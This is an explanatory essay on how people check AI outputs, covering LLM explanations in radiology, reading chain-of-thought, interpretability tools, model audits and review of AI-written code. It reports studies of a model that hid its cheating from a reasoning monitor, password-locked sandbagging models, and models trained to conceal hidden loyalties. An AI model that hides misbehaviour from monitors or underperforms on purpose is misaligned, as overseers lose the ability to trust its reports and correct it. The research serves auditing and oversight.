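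Verification also doesn't supply the right answer when the model is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a model that is right only 10% of the time but gives explanations that let people recognise every correct answer. In the formula, f is zero and h is the person's own accuracy. Someone right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with this model, and someone right 50% of the time would reach 55%.

### Explanations from language models

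Language models can explain an answer in fluent prose, which gives the reader more to check than a heatmap does. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether such explanations help specialists. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. One group worked alone. The others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, first released in 2023, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

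The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the group with the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The rates at which they accepted its diagnoses only partly support this:

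| Form of advice | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues report separate rates for correct and incorrect explanations. Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than the list of five. Compared with the plain diagnosis, it mainly led radiologists to accept more of the correct advice and did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. They accepted 94% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning contained errors and 91% when it did not, so the errors apparently did not deter them.

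The step-by-step advice was also right more often, in 80% of the cases against 75% for the plain diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in one statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where advice could have made a difference, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

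GPT-4 alone was 80% accurate, better than every group of radiologists. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning often recognized that a diagnosis was wrong but didn't know the right one. They rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses, but they must have replaced fewer than four in ten with the right one, because their overall accuracy was still lower than the model's.

The results are worse when people cannot check an answer at all, as in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which showed people a language model's solutions. Some also saw the model's written reasoning, and others saw a summary of it or an explanation the model wrote afterwards. The reasoning and the later explanations were "persuasive but not informative" because they led people to accept more answers, whether correct or not.

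An organisation can test whether explanations help its reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones. It can give reviewers a set of outputs that it already knows to be right or wrong, and show explanations to half of the reviewers, chosen at random. If the explanations help, the reviewers who see them will fix more of the wrong outputs without overruling more of the correct ones. If those reviewers fix fewer of the wrong outputs and also overrule fewer of the correct ones, the explanations are mainly making people agree with the system.

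### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and people often read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Whether the reasoning shows what produced the answer is a separate question from whether its steps support the answer.

A model's written reasoning influences its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models. Without the hints, each model included a certain expected item in more than 99% of its answers. With them, the two Qwen models included it in less than 15% of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 26% or 44%, depending on the kind of hint.

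A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, and training can make this worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when it mentioned cheating on its tasks in its reasoning. The model then mentioned cheating less often, but it kept cheating without revealing it. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was cheating less. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

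An explanation can help a reader judge a single answer even if it leaves out how the model found that answer. If a model solves an equation by some unknown route and then writes out a valid derivation, the reader can check the derivation and accept the solution. The reader needs steps that really lead to the answer, and models do not always provide them.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined this with models trained on grade-school mathematics, where software can check every step. Even models trained only on valid reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of their correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Models trained on reasoning from unrelated problems still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly, though they never wrote a valid chain of steps.

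A wrong step is therefore weak evidence of a wrong answer. Somebody who overruled every answer whose reasoning contained an invalid step would overturn 31.6% of the correct answers to those hard problems. By the formula, this would lower accuracy whenever the model was right more than 76% of the time, even if the person fixed every wrong answer. An invalid step is a good reason to work through the problem again before deciding whether to reverse the answer.

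People also miss many of the flaws. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and they often kept trusting the model because they had not noticed the error. They were worst at detecting omissions. To notice a missing step or an ignored fact, the reader has to know that it belongs there.

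Longer explanations are harder to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to find errors in long chains of reasoning said the chains were repetitive and poorly organised. They had trouble following passages where the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier idea. Some examined the initial plan, others the key assumptions, and others the points where the model kept repeating itself.

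Several of them gave up on judging the reasoning by itself and instead looked claims up in a browser or compared them with what they already knew. Fok and Weld's theory suggests that this is the right approach. A lawyer who receives a ten-page argument from a language model can open the court decision the argument depends on and check whether the argument describes it accurately. This takes a few minutes and gives the lawyer evidence that did not come from the model.

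## Looking for faults in a trained model

Before a hospital or a bank starts to use a model, somebody has to decide whether the model as a whole is sound. An engineer who finds out why the model makes a certain kind of mistake may be able to prevent all mistakes of that kind, while a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer prevents only that one. The engineer also has more time than the reviewer and can run the model on any input. But in experiments, people have often approved faulty models after looking at pictures and charts of how the models work. These pictures and charts seem more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding whether a model is sound.

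### A model that reads a hospital's tag

Doctors can estimate how mature a child's bones are from an X-ray of the hand. Suppose a hospital trains a model to do this, and every training scan of the youngest children carries a tag with the hospital's initials. The tag has nothing to do with bones, but it predicts the answer, so the model may learn to rely on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately built models with this fault.

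The same model could go wrong in other ways. Clerks may have recorded the wrong age group for some of the training scans. A programming error may have reset some of the weights to random values. Or a clinic may send the model scans unlike any in its training data, such as X-rays of feet. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), covers these three faults as well as misleading cues.

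Mislabelled data and damaged weights tend to lower a model's accuracy, so an ordinary test can reveal them. In the 2020 study, a model that told birds from dogs scored 94% on test pictures. When the researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures, it scored 88%.

A misleading cue is harder to catch because it can make the model look better. If the test scans come from the same hospital as the training scans, they carry the same tags, and a model that relies on them will score well. It will fail at a hospital that doesn't use the tag, or that puts it on every scan. The researchers produced a similar fault in the bird and dog model by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When they showed the model pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, it labeled 97% of them with the animal it had seen against that background.

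### From a suspicion to a test

An engineer looking for a misleading cue has to start with a suspicion, which may come from knowing how the hospital collected its scans or from the model's mistakes. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to group mistakes that have the same cause. For each test scan, the software estimates how much removing each training example in turn and retraining the model would change the model's error. It then groups the test scans that the training data influenced in similar ways. If the misread scans in one group all have a tag in the corner, the engineer can investigate whether the tag misled the model.

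The engineer next chooses a tool. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study tested three kinds. The first was feature attributions, in the form of heatmaps. The second was concept tests, which measure how much a concept the engineer has chosen, such as a tag or a pattern of stripes, matters to a prediction. The third ranks training examples by how much they influenced a prediction.

The engineer then inspects the model with the tool. To check for the tag with a heatmap, the engineer needs a scan that has the tag, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The heatmap also has to show what influenced the model towards "youngest group", the answer that goes with the tag.

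Even a heatmap that highlights the tag doesn't settle the matter, because Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it. The engineer therefore has to test the suspicion on new inputs. One way is to collect untagged scans that the model does not assign to the youngest group, paste the tag onto each of them, and calculate

reliance score = scans that the model now assigns to the youngest group ÷ all scans in the test

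The 2022 study counted a model as relying on a cue if the score was above 85%, and as sound if the score was below 10% for every cue and every answer. If pasting the tag onto 200 scans changes the model's answer on 180 of them, the score is 90% and the model counts as relying on the tag. This test doesn't require understanding the network, but it can only find cues that someone thinks to test.

### Judging a model from heatmaps

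The 2020 study also tested whether people can recognise a faulty model from heatmaps. The researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for classifying animals. For each model, participants saw pictures of four breeds of dog, the model's predictions and a heatmap for each picture. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the company should sell the model.

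The sound model received a median rating of 3 or 4, depending on the type of heatmap, and the model trained on mislabelled data received 1 or 2. Participants also rejected the model with damaged weights and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. But most participants said they had decided from the predictions, because they could see that the model was naming the wrong breeds. The ratings therefore don't show that the heatmaps helped.

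The model that relied on backgrounds received a median of 2 or 3, and some participants recommended selling it. Most participants noticed that its heatmaps failed to highlight the part of the picture they expected, but they didn't treat this as a strong enough reason to reject the model.

Relying on the predictions was sensible for people who knew what dogs look like. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about. Most people could not tell that a model's estimate of a bone's age was wrong, so they would have to use the heatmap or trust the model.

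Some methods produced nearly the same heatmap after the researchers reset the upper layers of a network to random values. Heatmaps for mislabelled training pictures also looked much like those for the same pictures with correct labels. In either case, an engineer would have learned little from a sensible-looking heatmap about whether the model had the fault.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The participants in the 2020 study did not have to work out what an unknown cue might be from a set of explanations alone. The 2022 study looked at this problem directly. It asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one group, chosen at random, that a model might rely on misleading cues. These were the median ratings:

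| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw a concept test clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they were given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are unreliable for finding a cue that the user does not already suspect.

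The table also suggests that the warning may not have made people better at telling the models apart. People who saw the concept test rated the faulty model one point below the sound one with or without the warning, and the warning lowered both ratings by a point. In signal detection terms, the warning shifted their criterion without changing their sensitivity, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure of this.

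Heatmaps fail here for several reasons. An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged scans. On those scans, the faulty bone-age model's heatmaps differed from a sound model's, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, where 1 would mean identical. But an engineer normally has no sound model to compare with, and the difference wouldn't show that a tag was the cause. Some cues are also hard to see in any picture. When the cue was a slight background blur, heatmaps did not reliably reveal it, even to someone who knew about it.

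### Data scientists and their charts

Most of those participants were not professionals, but Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people who work with models for a living. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, they watched 11 data scientists and other machine-learning staff at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. Participants used one of two popular tools that chart how much each factor, such as age or education, contributes to the predictions.

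One problem concerned missing data. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers had replaced the person's age with 38, the average. The model therefore learned to associate being exactly 38 with a high income, and the chart for age had a spike there. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the spike, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant decided that it made sense, reasoning, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran a statistical test on the data and was reassured when it agreed with the chart. This agreement was not evidence that the pattern was real, because the chart and the test both depended on the same corrupted data.

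The chart accurately showed that the model treated 38-year-olds differently. To find the fault, participants had to ask why 38-year-olds would differ in the real world. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, Kaur and colleagues showed some of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. Compared with people who saw the correct charts, these participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to express suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards using the model.

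In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024) measured what interpretability tools add by asking 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar model and its data. Every participant had a programming notebook, and most also had one of four tools.

| Tools | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook only | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
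| Notebook and ready-made charts (two tools) | 42–44% | 3.9–4.6 minutes |
| Notebook and interactive tools (two tools) | 41–42% | 3.3–4.6 minutes |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40% on average. The people with interpretability tools scored barely higher. Kaur and colleagues argue that these participants stopped as soon as they found an answer that looked good enough. People without the tools wrote more code and read more documentation.

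The comparison was somewhat unfair to the tools, because the researchers wrote one wrong option for each question to look like the obvious answer to someone reading the charts. People with only the notebook could also ask for hints, at least one of which contained a chart, and they used about three of the five available. Charts may therefore still contain useful information, but the experiment shows that a ready-made one can lead a professional to stop after four minutes on a job that takes twenty. Making the tools interactive did not help, and participants found the interactive versions more tiring than the static charts.

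### Predicting what activates a unit

Other researchers have tried to understand networks from the inside, one small part at a time. An image network contains thousands of units, each responding strongly to some pictures and weakly to others. If people understand a unit, they should be able to predict how strongly it will respond to a new picture.

Researchers test this with a method from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception by asking people to make many simple choices. In an experiment from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), one side of the screen showed participants pictures that strongly activated a unit, and the other side showed pictures that barely activated it. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, and participants had to choose the one that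 activated the unit more strongly.

Guessing gives 50%. Because one of the two photographs is always right, a person can't raise their score by being generally willing to say "yes", as they could if they judged one photograph at a time. For a task like this, sensitivity is

d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

The experiment compared synthetic pictures with ordinary photographs as examples. Software makes the synthetic pictures by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Researchers had hoped that these pictures would isolate exactly what a unit detects. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures (a d′ of about 1.3) and 92% of the time with photographs (a d′ of about 2.0), and they answered faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on units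 that looked especially easy to interpret.

The test was easy by design, because the new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. It also didn't show whether people knew *what* in a photograph had activated the unit. A unit that responds to pictures of dogs might detect the dog's face, its fur or the grass behind it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

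They were right 60% of the time without examples, presumably because they could guess that the main object mattered. With examples, they were right 66% to 68% of the time, and synthetic pictures gave no significant advantage over photographs. An engineer needs to know which part of a picture matters to find a misleading cue, and the examples helped only a little with this.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks and found none easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time. The largest had 13 times as many weights as the smallest, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Larger networks might have been easier to understand because they have more units, so each unit could have a single job. The study collected more than 130,000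 responses about 767 units. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks.

That 80% also depended on using extreme photographs. When the researchers chose new photographs whose activations were slightly less extreme, though still within about 1% of the extremes, accuracy dropped sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise the pictures that activated a unit most strongly, but this helped them much less in judging how it responded to others.

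All nine networks are tiny by current standards. A network may also spread an idea over many units, so testing single units could miss what people might understand about groups of them. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing every unit this way in GoogLeNet alone would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Auditing a model that hides a fault

In an auditing exercise, one team plants faults in some models and another team tries to find them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise, inspired by an earlier one by Marks and colleagues. The planted fault was sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before deciding what safeguards to use, so a model that sandbags could end up with too few.

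The red team trained five language models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were sound but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team, of three or four people, had 160 hours of working time to tell which was which. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use simple classifiers, called probes, to look for signs of deception in the models' activations.

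The team identified one of the two sandbagging models but also wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbagging. The probes did point to one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to unusual behavior in sound models, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust the probes.

The blue team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time they judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved a sound model too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, because the training brings out the ability either way.

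With one blue team and so few models, the exercise cannot give a reliable hit rate for auditors in general. The red team was also trying to fool the blue team, and faults that arise by accident, such as reliance on a hospital's tag, may be easier to find. But unlike the earlier exercise, this one included sound models designed to look suspicious, which exposed false alarms by the blue team that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

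### Tools that suggest what to test

Since 2023, many researchers have placed their hopes in sparse autoencoders. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses the model's activations as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. In one common version, training minimises

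‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the original set of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and z lists the strength of each feature. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. Another language model can then read the texts that activate a feature and label it, for example as "Arabic text".

The results have been mixed. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. This isn't surprising, since the reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after results like these.

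Peng and colleagues reply that these tests involved concepts that people had already chosen. They think sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought of. For example, researchers have used them to find what sorts of headlines attract readers, without listing the possibilities in advance. A similar method applied to the bone-age model could rank features by how often they appear in scans that the model assigns to the youngest group. If "printed letters" came near the top, the engineer would have a reason to try pasting the tag.

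The ranking would not prove anything by itself. A feature's name may be wrong, and a long list will contain coincidences. If an engineer checks 10,000 irrelevant features with a statistical test that has a false alarm rate of 5%, about 500 will look important. But engineers need an idea of what to look for before they can test anything, and a false lead does little harm when they can test it quickly.

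Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* whether the tools supply good ideas in practice, using an AI agent as the auditor instead of a person. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent could chat with a model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

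| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many opening passages for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations that another auditing agent held with the model | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools produced a large and varied set of outputs for the agent to read, without looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model in the test. This counts against Peng and colleagues' argument, since the agent was looking for something unknown. However, the researchers who studied headlines could rank features by how well they predicted the number of readers, while the agent had no such outcome and saw only the features that 50 general prompts had activated.

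Some tools produced useful evidence but still did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes hardly used a tool, could not separate the important results from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had similar trouble with the spike at age 38.

The scoring suits a tool for generating hypotheses. Every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the test could not measure false alarms, and an agent could succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten. Such a list is not enough reason to reject a model, but an auditor can test each guess. If one guess is that the model defers too readily to users, the auditor can ask the model a few hundred factual questions, ask them again with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes.

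## Reviewing code written by AI

A program written by a model is easier to check than the model itself, because people can read, run and test the program. Programmers have long checked one another's code in the same ways. But models now produce code much faster than people can read it. Most experiments on how people review this code have also measured the reviewers' trust, time or opinions, not how many faults they find.

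### What changes when the author is a model

In an ordinary code review, the author has thought through a plan, and somebody else checks the result. When a model writes the code, the person who would have been the author becomes the reviewer, so nobody may have thought the plan through. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, add that code is harder to understand for someone who did not write it, and that a model's bugs may differ from the ones people make.

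AI-written code also tends to look plausible throughout. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that AI models had written from the same descriptions. The AI versions had about half as many lines and branches, and a more uniform style. They may have had fewer branches because the models left out checks for unusual inputs. Other possible reasons are that the human versions had grown over years of repairs, or that the models had less information about the rest of the project.

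Untidy code is therefore little help to a reviewer as a sign of trouble. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify. The hard ones came from misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, all of which can occur in tidy code.

A reviewer can ask either a colleague or a model what its code is for, but the model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners how they review changes written by people and by AI. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. They were also twice as likely to pause a review of AI-written code because nobody clearly owned it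 (29.3% against 14.6%). These answers are self-reported, and reviewers may be less strict when they are busy.

There is also much more code to review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Developers on these projects added 281% more lines of code in the first month, but the increase wore off after about two months. The paper also cites data from more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% longer reviewing each change.

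### Five ways to check, and what each can miss

Suppose an analyst wants the average age of a clinic's patients and has two tables, one of patients and one of visits. A model writes code that joins the tables and averages the ages, so each patient is counted once per visit. If the only patients are an 80-year-old who came four times and a 30-year-old who came once, the code gives 70 instead of 55.

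When the analyst runs the code, it finishes without an error and prints a believable age. Running a program exposes crashes and absurd results, but not a wrong answer that looks normal.

A reviewer could find the fault by reading the code, but only if they ask whether a patient can appear more than once in the joined table. Joining tables and averaging a column are both ordinary steps, and each is written correctly.

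An automated test would catch the fault if the test data included a patient with two visits. Somebody has to think of that case, and a model that overlooked it when writing the code may overlook it again when writing the tests. Tests can also leave out whole kinds of requirements, such as security. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes a benchmark, BaxBench, in which attackers could exploit about half of the AI-written server programs that worked correctly.

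Comparing the output with a known result works well here because the analyst can calculate the average for two patients by hand. It is harder when a program simulates something nobody has measured. If the known result is old, the analyst also cannot detect an error smaller than the change expected since that result was produced.

Another model might recognise the double counting, which is a common mistake. But it can't tell from the code alone whether the analyst wanted an average over patients or over visits. It may also miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, especially if both are copies of the same model.

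### What people do

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 506 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, most of them at American universities. Each person described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided whether the output was acceptable.

| Way of checking | Share of accounts that mention it |
|---|---|
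| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a graph it produced | 16.2% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Running a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% |
| Asking a different AI tool | 0.4% |

Some of these figures are probably too low, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote down. Somebody who mentioned looking at a graph, for example, must also have run the code that drew it. Even so, few people seem to have used a check that would catch the double counting.

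People's confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to how they checked. It was correlated with their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. A research group therefore can't tell from a colleague's confidence whether anyone has tested the code.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of the professional developers studied said they read every line of AI-written code. Screen recordings showed that the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when allowed to use AI.

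Two earlier studies shaped much of this research. Mozannar and colleagues found, according to O'Brien and colleagues, that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, spent a substantial share of their time verifying its suggestions instead of writing code. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 47 participants an AI assistant for programming tasks that involved security. Rahman and colleagues report that these participants wrote less secure code than the others and were more confident that it was secure. Today's models are far more capable, so the difference in security may no longer hold. The misplaced confidence may last longer, because it depends on the people as well as on the model.

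*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a small study of 14 coding sessions with AI assistants, suggests that people still overlook security. Only 2 participants caught security problems that their instructions had not mentioned. One noticed that the AI-written code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were any further security concerns. The rest either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

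### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

One simple remedy would be to label AI-written code so that reviewers take more care. Researchers have tested this by putting different labels on the same code.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it carried the label. Their eye movements, which tend to be shorter in detailed reading, did not change in length. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers deliberately did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear what the extra time achieved.

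In a larger experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. Saying in the description that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its supposed author, but they rated the same code higher when the author had a senior title. Nearly all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, and some may not have noticed the mention of AI.

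Butler and colleagues focused on ratings rather than on how many of the planted bugs people caught. But it isn't encouraging that some engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, and that the researchers eventually had to require at least one comment.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) comes closer to measuring detection. In this experiment, 385 participants decided whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of which were wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but labeling the author as a person or an AI made no significant difference.

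The best evidence for labelling code as AI-written comes from an older laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The 28 participants were poor at recognising AI-written code, and those who knew where it came from searched more and repaired it better. Their task was to repair the code, so they had a reason to keep looking until it worked, whereas a reviewer who only has to approve or reject a change can stop much sooner.

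A label will also stop being useful as AI comes to write most code, because nearly all code will carry it. The result on complexity suggests that it would be more useful to ask the model for a simpler version before anyone reviews the code.

### AI models as reviewers

Many teams now have a second model review each change. Shen and colleagues measured how well this works by having three Claude models review 90 patches, which are changes meant to fix a reported problem. AI agents had written the patches for Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a further check of the labels. The models could read the project and run their own tests but could not see the stricter ones.

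Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers. These were the hit rates at the lowest and highest settings:

| Reviewer | Wrong patches caught, low effort | Wrong patches caught, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |

Across all nine combinations of model and setting, the reviewers caught 41% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. In most cases where they rejected a wrong patch, they named the defect that the stricter tests had exposed.

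Some of the misses may not be real, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report may not have specified the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those patches, the advantage of high effort was no longer statistically supported. The patches in the study were also unusually hard to judge, since every wrong one had already passed a set of tests. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs such reviews, though their results do little to promote it.

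Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong, or 167 out of 1,000. At the average rates, the AI reviewer would reject 69 of these 167 and about 71 of the correct patches, so about half of its rejections would be mistaken. The share of wrong patches would fall from 16.7% before review to about 11.4% among those it approved. That improvement is worth the cost, which averages around 9 cents a review for Opus, provided that nobody treats approval as proof that a patch is correct.

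Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. If each independently catches half of the faults, together they catch 75%. If both miss the same faults, they still catch 50%.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI reviewers made, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Some of the other 83.4% may still have been correct, since developers may have thought them too trivial to bother with or never looked at them.

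### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig, and memory errors kept causing crashes. In May 2026 he had Claude translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. According to his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

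Reading 535,000 lines at 400 lines an hour would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. The change that Sumner merged added more than a million lines, which would take over a year to read. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would take 195 people, each reading 400 lines an hour. They would still not catch everything, since the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment missed half of the faults even though they read fewer than 100 lines an hour.

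Sumner relied mainly on other checks. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found that the new code passed a block of memory to a library but freed it before the library had used it. The code had compiled and looked plausible. Sumner also monitored the process for most of the 11 days, and when he found a problem, he changed the instructions that had caused it instead of correcting the code by hand.

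The other main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million comparisons. The suite is written in TypeScript, not Zig, so it could test the new program without being translated. According to a Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), the whole suite passed on six platforms before the merge, and nobody had removed or skipped any tests.

This shows that the new program behaved as expected in every case the suite covers, but not how it behaves in other cases. The same report mentions 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the translation and stopped working afterward. The developers say they have fixed them, but the tests and the AI reviewers had presumably missed them.

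In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million lines that no person has reviewed, when it failed to catch so many bugs in the old code. Neither Kelley nor Sumner is a neutral observer, but Kelley is right that passing these tests never meant that Bun was free of bugs. Still, a translation only has to behave like the original, and an existing test suite is much better at checking that than at finding bugs the original already had. Most new software has no original to compare with, so its tests don't have this advantage.

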